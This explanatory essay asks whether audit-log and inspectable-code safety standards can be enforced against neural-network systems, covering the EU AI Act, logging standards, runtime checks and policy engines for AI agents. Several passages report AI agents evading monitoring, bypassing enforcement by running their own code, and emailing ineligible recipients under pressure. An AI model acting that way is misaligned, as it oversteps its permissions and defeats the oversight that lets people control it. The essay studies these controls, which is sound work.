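# Can a standard built on audit logs and inspectable code be enforced against AI systems that learn their behaviour?

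## What the standard requires and how a learned system differs from written software

Safety rules for software usually depend on an outside inspector being able to examine the program, the numerical limits it must keep to, and the record of what it did. The strictest version requires readable code, fixed numerical limits, and an audit log, which is an automatic record of events from which a third party can reconstruct what the system did. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether such a standard can be enforced against a system built on a neural network. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training, not from instructions written by a programmer.

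Suppose an inspector must decide whether to approve a driverless truck for a warehouse. One rule is that the truck may not exceed 1 metre per second while a person is within 3 metres. The manufacturer provides the source code, the list of limits and the logs from six months of trials. The inspector must judge whether the truck will obey the rule next month, with people and pallets in positions that never came up in the trials. These documents usually contain enough for a reasoned answer if programmers wrote the driving logic, but if a neural network computes the speed, the inspector may be unable to tell even when the documents are complete.

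### Source code, weights and the learned policy

Source code consists of instructions that people or software tools write in a programming language, and a reviewer can read it line by line. In the truck with hand-written driving logic, one line compares the distance to the nearest person with 3.0, and the next caps the speed at 1.0. The inspector can find both lines without starting the truck. Engineers call this static inspection, which means examining an artefact without running it, either by reading it or by automated analysis.

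A neural network also has source code, but that code alone does not determine how the network behaves. The program that runs the network, called its inference code, loads a large file of numbers, called weights, and does arithmetic with them. It multiplies the incoming measurements by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to each sum (one common choice replaces every negative number with zero) and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. These instructions are short and general. The same code can make the truck slow down near people with one set of weights, and may make it speed up with another set of the same size. The learned policy is the mapping from situations to actions that results from running the inference code with a particular set of weights, and the warehouse rule applies to this policy.

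Training sets the weights by repeated correction. Suppose a network has a single weight, 0.5, and its output is the input multiplied by that weight. For an input of 2, the output is 1.0. The training example gives 1.6 as the right answer, so the squared error is (1.0 − 1.6)² = 0.36. The slope of this error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1.0 − 1.6) × 2 = −2.4. The slope is negative, so a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. The training program moves the weight against the slope, here by a tenth of the slope's size, from 0.5 to 0.74. The output for the same input becomes 1.48, and the squared error drops to about 0.014. Real training does this for millions or billions of weights at once, over many examples. When there is no right answer to copy, as in learning to drive by trial and error, training instead uses a score for how well the system did.

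People write the training program, choose the examples and define what counts as an error, but nobody writes a weight's value, such as 0.74, or decides what any particular weight is for.

Some learned systems keep adjusting their weights in use, and the European Union's legal definition of an AI system covers them. But developers can also freeze the weights before release, which makes the file as static as source code. An inspector can then open the file, copy it, and compare it digit by digit with the version that passed the tests, but cannot read it like code. If the truck's network had two weights and braked whenever 0.8 × speed − 0.3 × distance was above zero, a reviewer could work out the rule by hand. With several million weights, each output depends on a large share of them together, and the 3-metre rule does not appear in the file as a number or a line.

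### What the three demands achieve for written software

With readable code, a reviewer can check that each requirement has lines that carry it out and that each line serves a requirement. This reveals requirements that were never implemented and code that may not belong. The tracing is useful because the lines also control the behaviour. If the inspector thinks 3 metres is too close, a programmer changes 3.0 to 4.0 and the truck slows down a metre earlier, while the rest of its driving stays much the same. The learned truck has no such line. Editing the inference code changes the calculation in every situation, and nobody can tell in advance what changing a single weight will do. The manufacturer can retrain on better examples, but retraining may change all the weights, including those behind behaviour the inspector had already accepted.

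Written software is messier than this suggests. Large programs can have millions of lines that interact in ways their programmers did not intend, and a program that correctly compares a distance with 3.0 can still produce the wrong result if the sensor reports the wrong distance. But a reviewer who doubts a written rule can start with the code that implements it.

A threshold is a fixed number that a measurement must meet, and it can apply either to a single action or to the certification of a whole system. The limit of 1 metre per second is an action threshold, because it determines whether a speed is allowed at each moment. A requirement that the truck detect a person in 99.9% of test runs is a certification threshold, which the whole system passes or fails before anyone uses it. In hand-written driving logic, the action threshold is a number in the code. A neural network contains no such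 number, although engineers can add one in a runtime check, which is written code outside the learned policy that allows, blocks or replaces each action the network outputs. Only the certification threshold can apply to the learned policy itself, and it concerns how the truck performed in the tests.

When a written program has done something wrong, an engineer can use the audit log to rerun the same version on the same inputs and see which branch it takes. The engineer can then trace the error to a line of code, and that line to a requirement, so the manufacturer knows what to correct and the authority knows which rule the correction serves. With a learned system, the same exercise leads only to a file of weights. Rerunning the system may well reproduce the truck's speed to several decimal places without revealing anything a programmer could point to as the mistake.

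### What existing law demands

No law found so far requires readable code in the strict sense, where the component that determines the behaviour must consist of instructions a reviewer can read. Several rules come close. Aviation's software rules expect manufacturers to trace code to requirements, and the EU's Machinery Regulation lets national authorities demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they give reasons. But a duty to show the code is weaker than a duty to have code that explains the behaviour, and a manufacturer can meet the first duty by showing the few hundred lines that load the weights.

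The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains the fullest set of requirements for thresholds, documents and logs. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which are defined through Annexes I and III. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws. Most duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. Some fall on the deployer, who uses it.

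None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for the products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they did this because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The recital on this exemption refers to a system's design and does not mention retraining. This omission is awkward for learned systems, because new weights can change a system's behaviour without changing anything an engineer would normally call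 its design.

The warehouse truck is now a special case because the Omnibus took machinery out of the main body of the Act. It requires the European Commission to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including logging, and its rule on keeping logs. For other products, the Commission may limit particular duties, including logging, where sectoral law already gives equal or better protection.

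Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit its intended purpose. The Act sets no figures for these certification thresholds, so the provider has to choose and justify them.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and Annex IV lists the contents. The provider has to describe the following, among other things:

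- the intended purpose, the architecture and the general logic of the system and its algorithms;
- what the system is designed to optimise for, and the main design choices with the reasons for them;
- the training methods and the training data, with their origin and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the testing procedures, with metrics, test logs and dated, signed reports;
- human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management and any changes planned in advance.

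Small and medium-sized firms, and since the Omnibus also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply this information on a simplified form. The list covers training in more detail than a pure code standard would, but it includes neither the source code nor the weights. An authority can obtain the source code under Article 74(13) when documents and tests have not settled the matter. Annex VII gives notified bodies, the independent assessors whom some providers must use, access to the trained model and its relevant parameters on similar terms. Neither provision requires the provider to hand over something a person can understand.

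The Act's logging duty, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of it in operation. A substantial modification is a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

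The article prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The log must then show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. It need not include input that led to no match, so it may contain no record of a person whom the system should have recognised but missed. Providers of all other high-risk systems choose which events to log, within the three purposes. The article does not mention code, weights or the reasons for an output.

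Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. The technical documentation must stay available for ten years, so an authority investigating a harm that came to light late may find a full description of the system but no logs of what it did at the time.

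### The two logging standards

The Act leaves open what to log, and two technical standards are meant to fill the gap. The European Commission explains that, under the Act, a provider who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. The first standard written to support the Act deals with quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the two European standards bodies responsible, announced its publication in July 2026. The two logging standards are not as far along.

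ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is the European one that builds on it. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one ties it to the Act. Smith reports that in early June 2026 the international standard had just become a final draft and the European one had just entered public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment. It is unclear from public listings whether ISO has since published its standard. An undated StandICT.eu entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, still lists it as a final draft. DIN's project page for the German edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but the German version is itself a draft.

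CEN's catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first group of high-risk duties applies. The standard could be published sooner under an exceptional procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that an AI standard can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with the comments held over for the next version. It is uncertain whether the two bodies will use this procedure for prEN 18229-1.

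An earlier draft of the international text, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sorts the occasions for logging into three categories. The first is operation, including software errors, unusual inputs, and user requests and their outcomes. The second is automated monitoring for attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the domain the system was built for, and model drift, a gradual loss of fit between the model and the conditions it works in. The third is human oversight. Much of the monitoring category would be out of place in a standard for ordinary programs. It is included because a learned system can go wrong without any software error. The drafters write that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". They add that logging costs money and can slow the system down, which counts against logging everything.

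The European draft addresses the inspector's problem more directly. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to happen. A truck's failure to slow down would count, provided that somebody had specified beforehand when it should slow down. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, notes that the draft separates changes inside the system, such as in sensor values or performance, from changes in its users or surroundings. The provider must choose a level of traceability that matches the hazards. Where a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the logs have to last until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than the Act's six months.

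The draft's definition of traceability requires logs that show enough about how the system was functioning for an authority or the provider to verify that it was operating in conformity with the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is useful to know after an accident, but it is less than the inspector needed at the start. If the truck breaks the rule by driving at 2 metres per second past a worker standing beside it, the log can still meet this definition in full, provided the truck was running on the approved weights in the kind of warehouse its maker intended.

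### Three answers to the inspector's problem

One view is that written rules around the learned part are enough, because readable code can check every proposed action against fixed limits and enforce those limits whatever the weights contain. Another is that certification must also require what aviation calls learning assurance, which adds evidence about the data, the training and the trained model to the evidence about code. The most restrictive view is that authorities should certify only systems whose decision-making people can read, and keep the others out of high-risk uses.

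## The view that written rules around the learned part are enough

The truck's manufacturer could put a runtime check between the neural network and the motors. Written code would compare each speed the network outputs with the warehouse rule before that speed takes effect. The inspector could read this code in an afternoon. On the view that written rules are enough, the standard does not need to cover the network itself.

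Such a check would also make retraining easier to handle, because new weights do not alter its code. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial whose lead author works for the US Air Force, point out that a more complex controller does not make such a safeguard harder to verify, and that engineers need not verify it again when the controller changes. The manufacturer could retrain the truck every month and keep the same approved check.

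Most of the recent arguments for the view concern AI agents, in which a large language model (a neural network trained on text) chooses a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an email. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose that a separate program, which they call a policy engine, evaluate each action before it happens. The engine's "policies" are written rules, not a network's learned policy. An agent may take different steps each time it gets the same task, so nobody can verify its behaviour in advance, but the engine can still check each step against the rules. All three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that is developing such an engine.

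Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, argues from how institutions already treat powerful people. A doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a drug-interaction check and a valid registration, but nobody examines the doctor's reasoning.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reach a similar conclusion from the EU AI Act. They read Article 15(4) as requiring limits on an agent's privileges to be enforced outside the model, in the interface through which the agent reaches other software. An agent that summarises a user's email should get an interface that can read the inbox but has no function for sending or deleting. They say an instruction in the prompt to leave files alone is not a security control, because the model may fail to follow it or an attacker may get the model to disregard it.

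The engineering advice is sound, but its legal basis is weaker than they suggest. In the adopted text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities. It does not mention privileges or interfaces, and it does not obviously cover an agent that deletes files by mistake. Paragraph 4 covers errors and faults, and lets providers achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A provider could cite that provision in support of a runtime check, but no provider has to adopt redundancy.

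### From a proposed action to a recorded verdict

Salfeld-Nebgen considers an agent that has finished a piece of software and is trying to release it to users. The agent has no credentials to do this itself, so it must declare the action to a separate program, the hub. The hub returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the evidence required.

The agent next establishes the facts by collecting reports from the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each service signs its report cryptographically, and the signed text includes the request's identifier and an expiry time. The agent can therefore pass on the reports but cannot alter them or reuse reports from an earlier request.

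The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, confirms that nothing is missing, and then applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed and cover at least 80% of the code. At least two reviewers must have approved the code, with no comments left open, and the scanner must have found no high or critical vulnerabilities. If all these conditions are met, the hub releases the software or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so. Otherwise it refuses. It adds the decision and the evidence to a tamper-evident log, so that an outsider can later apply the same rule to the same facts.

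Every number in this rule is an action threshold that a reviewer can find and change, like the 3.0 in the truck's hand-written driving logic. The language model may have written the software and may have decided to release it, but it has no part in deciding whether the release goes ahead.

Other designs allow more than two verdicts. Kaptein and colleagues let the engine pass an action, block it, or pause it to give the agent a hint or ask a person. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system in which a rule that denies an action overrides one that sends it to a human reviewer, which in turn overrides one that allows it. An action that matches no rule goes to a reviewer. On 60,000 synthetic cases, the system allowed nothing that it should have stopped. When the researchers removed the check on evidence, it wrongly allowed 29% of the cases. The researchers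 generated the correct answers from the same ideas about evidence and review that the system enforces, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the comparison shows how much depends on checking the facts before applying the rules.

All of this assumes that agents cannot bypass the check. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where no action can take effect without passing through the engine, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the engine but could skip the call. They describe Kyvvu's agents as calling the engine before each step, which is enforcement only if the surrounding software makes the call unavoidable. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact a service directly, and they concede that complete interception is an unproven assumption about the architecture. They also say that if the engine fails, it must block everything wherever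 regulation requires a guarantee, so a single failure would stop every agent in the organisation.

Engineers can make the assumption largely true. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) describe Omega, a platform they built that runs agents at the lowest of three hardware privilege levels. The program that applies the rules runs at a higher level, where the agents cannot tamper with it, and intercepts their operations before they take effect.

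### When refusing an action is not enough

If the check blocks an email, nothing further happens, but a truck moving at 3 metres per second keeps moving after the check blocks its next command. Control engineers therefore pair the check with a second controller that can bring the machine to safety.

The standard design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network and need not be certified, normally runs the machine. A simpler baseline controller is certified to keep the machine within a defined safe region. A decision module, also certified, checks the machine's state and hands control to the baseline controller if the machine could leave the safe region before the next check. ASTM International, a standards body, sets out this kind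 of arrangement for aircraft in its standard practice F3269.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy a rule now from the smaller set in which the machine can keep satisfying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose the truck is travelling at 3 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Slowing to 1 metre per second takes 2 seconds and (3² − 1²) / 2 = 4 metres. To reach that speed by the time a person is 3 metres away, the monitor must start braking at 7 metres. If the person is walking towards the truck at 1.5 metres per second, they cover another 3 metres in those 2 seconds, so the switching distance becomes 10 metres, before any allowance for the monitor's own delay. Because the warehouse rule specifies 3 metres and the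 code specifies 10, a reviewer needs the physics to see that the code implements the rule.

Aircraft already use similar systems. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex main controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller in that case was the pilot, who, like a learned system, could not be inspected line by line.

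Later work has extended the design to more learned components. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the certificate for the baseline controller with further checks during operation. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and sometimes issued unsafe commands, yet the aircraft provably never collided. *GURU* (2026) applies the design to AI agents, and a rules engine chooses between the agents' output and that of a validated conventional algorithm.

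These proofs hold for a mathematical model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds if the real machine departs far enough from that model. On a wet floor that halves the truck's braking, the 4 metres it needs to stop become 8, and a monitor that switches at 7 metres will break the rule while running exactly as certified. Hobbs and colleagues also say that a runtime safeguard is meant to add to confidence in the primary controller and cannot replace it, whereas this view requires the safeguard to be enough on its own.

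### Several rules and one score

Some rules do not return a plain yes or no. In the scheme of Kaptein and colleagues, each rule j returns a number π_j between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the proposed action breaks that rule. The engine combines these numbers into a violation score:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all the rules. Each term 1 − π_j is the chance that the action complies with rule j, the product is the chance that it complies with all of them, and v is the chance that it breaks at least one. For three rules with scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the product is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.84, so v is about 0.16. The organisation chooses the values of v at which the engine pauses or blocks an action.

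Multiplying the terms is correct only if the breaches are independent, meaning that knowing an action breaks one rule does not change the odds that it breaks the others. Kaptein and colleagues do not state this assumption, and it will usually be false for two rules about the same danger. Without independence, the true figure in the example could be as low as 0.10, if any action that breaks one of the first two rules also breaks the third, or as high as 0.17, if no action ever breaks two. That range is narrow, but it widens quickly as rules are added. For twenty rules with a score of 0.05 each, the formula gives 0.64, while the true figure would be 0.05 if all twenty were versions of a single concern. Kaptein and colleagues do warn that many low scores can together block an action that no single rule would have blocked.

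This doesn't matter for most rules. A yes-or-no rule returns 0 or 1, and a single 1 makes v equal to 1. Six of the paper's eight example rules work this way, including the rule that a high-risk agent may not act outside the organisation without a person's prior approval. One of the other two rules gives each outgoing message a score, which is the highest sensitivity level of any data the agent has touched divided by the maximum level. If the highest level touched is 3 out of 5, the score is 0.6, but there is no reason to think that 60% of such messages are breaches. By the paper's own account, Kyvvu's engine treats its scores as indications of severity, and nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations.

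A person or a program also has to assign the sensitivity level. If a trained classifier does this by reading the documents, π_j depends on the classifier's weights, and the check is partly learned. Kaptein and colleagues require every rule to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output. A classifier with frozen weights can meet that requirement even if no one can read how it decides.

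### An experiment with and without the check

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) measured how much difference the written rules around a model make. The experiment simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff and 415 invented contact records. An agent running on the model deepseek-chat had to email quarterly results to existing clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main version of the data, 14 people met all three conditions.

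A simulated manager then sent up to six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, but never gave permission to drop a condition. In some runs the agent's prompt listed the three conditions, while in the others it described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting.

Voroshilov also tested four controls together with the vague prompt: a statement of the purpose repeated at every turn, a search tool that withheld ineligible records, a log, and a check before each email. The table gives the results for the runs with all six messages, 15 per condition.

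| Condition | Runs in which the agent searched too widely | Runs in which it emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions listed in the prompt, no controls | 15 | 4 |
| Vague prompt, no controls | 15 | 13 |
| Vague prompt, all four controls | 0 | 0 |
| Vague prompt, all controls except the restricted search | 11 | 0 |
| Vague prompt, only the log and the check before sending | 15 | 0 |

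Listing the conditions in the prompt cut the number of runs with a breach from 13 to 4. The abstract gives 2, but that figure comes from a milder version of the test, in which the manager sent only three messages. An instruction that still fails in 4 out of 15 runs is a poor substitute for a rule in code. This supports what Nannini and colleagues say about prompts.

The last row reports the closest test of the view. With a vague prompt and an unrestricted search, the agent tried to email ineligible people between 2 and 12 times in each run, and the code blocked every attempt. The drawbacks were that these runs took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 with all four controls, and that in two of them the agent emailed nobody. Voroshilov concludes that each control is sufficient by itself, although none of the reported conditions tested the restricted search alone.

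In the worst run without controls, the agent emailed 220 people. According to the abstract, 94% of them had given no demonstrable consent, but the paper's count is 131, or about 60%. The 94% figure is roughly the share who failed at least one of the three conditions.

A correctly written check should allow no breaches here, because each condition was a field in a database and the same conditions defined a breach. The result shows that pressure on the model does not weaken code outside it, but not whether rules that are harder to write would work as well. Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in AI governance advice, was also the only person to score the breaches, and tested a second model, gpt-4o, in only two runs, both without the controls.

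### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Checking actions one at a time can let through every step of a harmful plan. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action is routine, but by combining them the agent could take a company's records and destroy the originals. Spending limits have the same weakness. If purchases above €5,000 need human approval, an agent can still place three orders of €4,900 without it.

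Kaptein and colleagues designed their scheme to meet this objection. Their rules use a short running summary of everything the agent has done so far in the task, including the most sensitive data it has read, whether a person has approved anything, and how many steps it has taken. A rule can then block an outgoing email because the agent has read confidential data, even though it would allow reading the data or sending the email separately. Other rules use a record shared between agents. If a bank's advisory agent has seen a pending deal, such a rule can stop it from passing work to the trading agent. A spending rule could likewise add up a month's orders to the same supplier.

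These rules catch only sequences of actions that someone has anticipated. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not study the engine and plan around it, which they consider reasonable for current agents but fragile. That assumption may already be too generous, since Nannini and colleagues cite a survey in which agents trained by trial and error developed strategies for evading monitoring. The engine also cannot detect the individual actions in a script that an agent writes and runs as a single step, unless the platform breaks the script into separate operations. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that a harmful goal split into legitimate steps will get through.

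Narrower permissions are the better reply. In the discussion under the forum post, Remy Wehrung asks why anyone gave the agent all three powers. An agent that cannot delete anything needs no rule about deleting after exporting, so nobody has to foresee that sequence. But the agent also becomes less useful, and the organisation has to accept that before anything has gone wrong.

### Requirements that resist being written as rules

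Some duties cannot be turned into a runtime rule, a test that code applies before an action. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers criteria for telling which ones can and applies them to an imaginary purchasing agent. A requirement suits a runtime rule if the harm must be prevented in advance and is hard to undo, a machine can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule is precise and needs little judgement, and the outcome leaves clear evidence.

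| Requirement | Suitability for a runtime rule | Where Koch would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | High | Restricted vendor directory, and a check of the vendor's identity before each order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | Approval step during operation |
| The agent may use only the systems it needs | High to medium | Limited credentials, and authorisation of each tool and action |
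| Every action that changes something must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Recording during operation, with later storage and replay |
| The ranking of suppliers should remain fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, periodic audits, and human review of exceptions |

The duty of fairness fails on almost every criterion. Code can check whether a vendor is on an approved list, but nothing in a single ranking of suppliers shows whether the ranking is fair. Unfairness may appear only across hundreds of rankings, and people who see all of them may still disagree. A programmer could write a substitute rule, such as a minimum share of orders for small firms. The code would enforce that rule exactly, but people would disagree as much as before about whether it amounts to fairness. Many of the Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, raise this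 problem in their central decision.

The usual answer is to send such cases to a person, which works only if the cases are few enough to review properly. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large group of agents can generate more requests than people can seriously consider, and that a reviewer under time pressure may simply approve what appears on the screen.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues asked two people to judge 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law, and both would have allowed the same 80. The rule-based system allowed none of the other 70, but it sent 30 of the 80 to a reviewer. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, also allowed none of the 70 and agreed with the two people in 146 of the 150 cases. This weakens the case for having readable rules make the decision, though 70 cases are too few to reveal a rare failure.

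### Rules that depend on learned facts

The truck's check compares the distance to the nearest person with 3 metres, but another part of the system has to supply that distance. Suppose a neural network detects people in the camera images and misses a worker crouching behind a pallet. The check then receives no distance and lets the truck pass at full speed, which breaks the rule even though the check's code is readable and correct.

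Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can use a cryptographic signature to verify that a service signed a statement, but not that the statement is true. A true statement can also become false before the action takes place, for example if an authority revokes a licence. In VeriWeave Govern, a small trained model scores each piece of evidence before the written rules apply. Its scores differ from the observed frequencies by an average of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use them only to accept or reject evidence, not as probabilities.

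Learned components can at least report how uncertain their outputs are. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend that a component which identifies a pedestrian also report its uncertainty and the conditions under which its output is reliable, and return "unknown" when those conditions do not hold. The truck's check could then slow the truck whenever the answer is unknown. This catches errors that the network flags as uncertain, but not cases where it misses a worker with high confidence.

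A stronger reply is to write the rule using only facts that can be measured without a trained network. A laser scanner measures the distance to an object by timing reflected light, and engineers can test it like any other instrument. But a simple scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the truck would have to slow down for every shelf. A person could confirm the facts for a purchase order, but not for a truck that needs an answer within a tenth of a second. If the manufacturer wants the truck to slow down for people and drive normally past pallets, the check has to rely on a trained network, and an inspector cannot learn how often that network is wrong by reading the check's code.

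## The view that certification must reach the data and the training

The truck's runtime check depends on a trained network to locate people, so supporters of learning assurance want certification to cover that network too, including its training data and the training itself. They argue that a code review of a learned system examines the wrong thing. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other organisations, states that data essentially determine how a learned component behaves, whereas instructions determine how classical software behaves.

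### One line of code and two opposite trucks

A very small network shows what they mean. It has one input, x, and two trained numbers, w and b:

y = max(0, w·x + b)

In this example, x is the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle, and the truck brakes whenever y is above 0. The table shows what the same line of code does with two pairs of numbers.

| Trained numbers | y at 20 metres | y at 40 metres | Behaviour |
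|---|---|---|---|
| w = −1, b = 30 | 10, so it brakes | 0, so it drives on | Brakes below 30 metres |
| w = 1, b = −30 | 0, so it drives on | 10, so it brakes | Brakes only above 30 metres |

The second truck stops for distant obstacles and drives into near ones. A reviewer who reads the code finds a multiplication, an addition and a comparison with zero, all correct, and has no grounds for approving one truck and rejecting the other.

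### What DO-178C asks for

DO-178C is the main standard for software on board aircraft. It assigns each piece of software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Most of its requirements become stricter towards Level A. Two of them, traceability and structural coverage, are particularly hard to apply to neural networks.

Traceability is the two-way matching of requirements and code. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, explain that this lets a manufacturer justify every line of code on board. In the braking example, the line of code traces to the same requirement in both trucks, which is to calculate the network's output. The trucks differ in w and b, and in a large network nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

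The problem starts with the requirements, before anyone writes code. Vidot and colleagues give the example of software that finds a runway in a camera image. Nobody can describe in words every way a runway may look in all weather and light, so developers collect many images and hope these will cover what the written requirement leaves out. Developers therefore cannot trace the requirement through to the implementation, because the requirement is incomplete and the weights are unreadable.

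Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, then check which parts of the program ran. If a part never ran, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may perform a function that nobody required. At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, and Level A also requires evidence that each condition within a decision can affect the result by itself.

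Tests at 20 and 40 metres meet this demand for both trucks, because for each truck one distance gives a positive number and the other a negative one, so the comparison with zero comes out both ways. The tests show that the second truck fails to brake at 20 metres, but coverage is 100% for both the safe truck and the dangerous one. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an earlier experiment on a neural network in which a single randomly picked input achieved full code coverage.

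A slightly larger network can pass both tests and still be wrong:

y = max(0, 30 − x − 20·[max(0, x − 24) − 2·max(0, x − 24.5) + max(0, x − 25)])

At 20 metres the bracket is 0 and y is 10, so the truck brakes. At 40 metres the bracket is 16 − 31 + 15 = 0 and y is 0, so it drives on. Both results are right, and together the two tests cover both branches of every "max". But at 24.5 metres the bracket is 0.5, and 30 − 24.5 − 10 is negative, so the truck fails to brake. It also fails to brake at every other distance from about 24.3 to 24.7 metres.

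To create this gap in hand-written logic, a programmer would have to add an exception for those distances. Tests at 20 and 40 metres would never run the exception, and the coverage report would show it as unexecuted. In the network, the gap comes from the values of the weights and leaves no code unexecuted, so structural coverage will not find it.

### How a network can pass at Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless argue that a neural network can meet DO-178C without changes to the standard, provided it is certified at Level D, the lowest level at which a failure has any effect on safety. They treat training as part of designing the wider system, which comes before software development. The written requirements that guide the training count as the high-level software requirements. The trained network, including its weights, counts as the low-level requirements, the detailed design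 from which programmers write code. Engineers already work similarly when they draw a control system as a diagram and turn the diagram into software.

At Level D, the standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements, source code or structural coverage. The manufacturer must still write accurate and consistent high-level requirements, test the finished program against them with normal and abnormal inputs, and show that it runs properly on the aircraft's computer. A manufacturer can do all of this for a network with frozen weights.

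The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on how the manufacturer classifies the weights. They would pass as low-level requirements, but another DO-178C category seems to fit them better. This is the parameter data item, a file, such as a configuration table, that changes what a program does without changing its code. Even at Level D, such a file must be correct and complete. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible to verify all the behaviour that a large file of weights produces, so they advise against using this category, under which the weights would fail.

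The network passes at Level D because the standard requires little examination of the internals of software whose failure would have only minor effects. That reason does not apply at Level C, where the network would have to meet the objectives for low-level requirements.

### Tracing the weights and the test data

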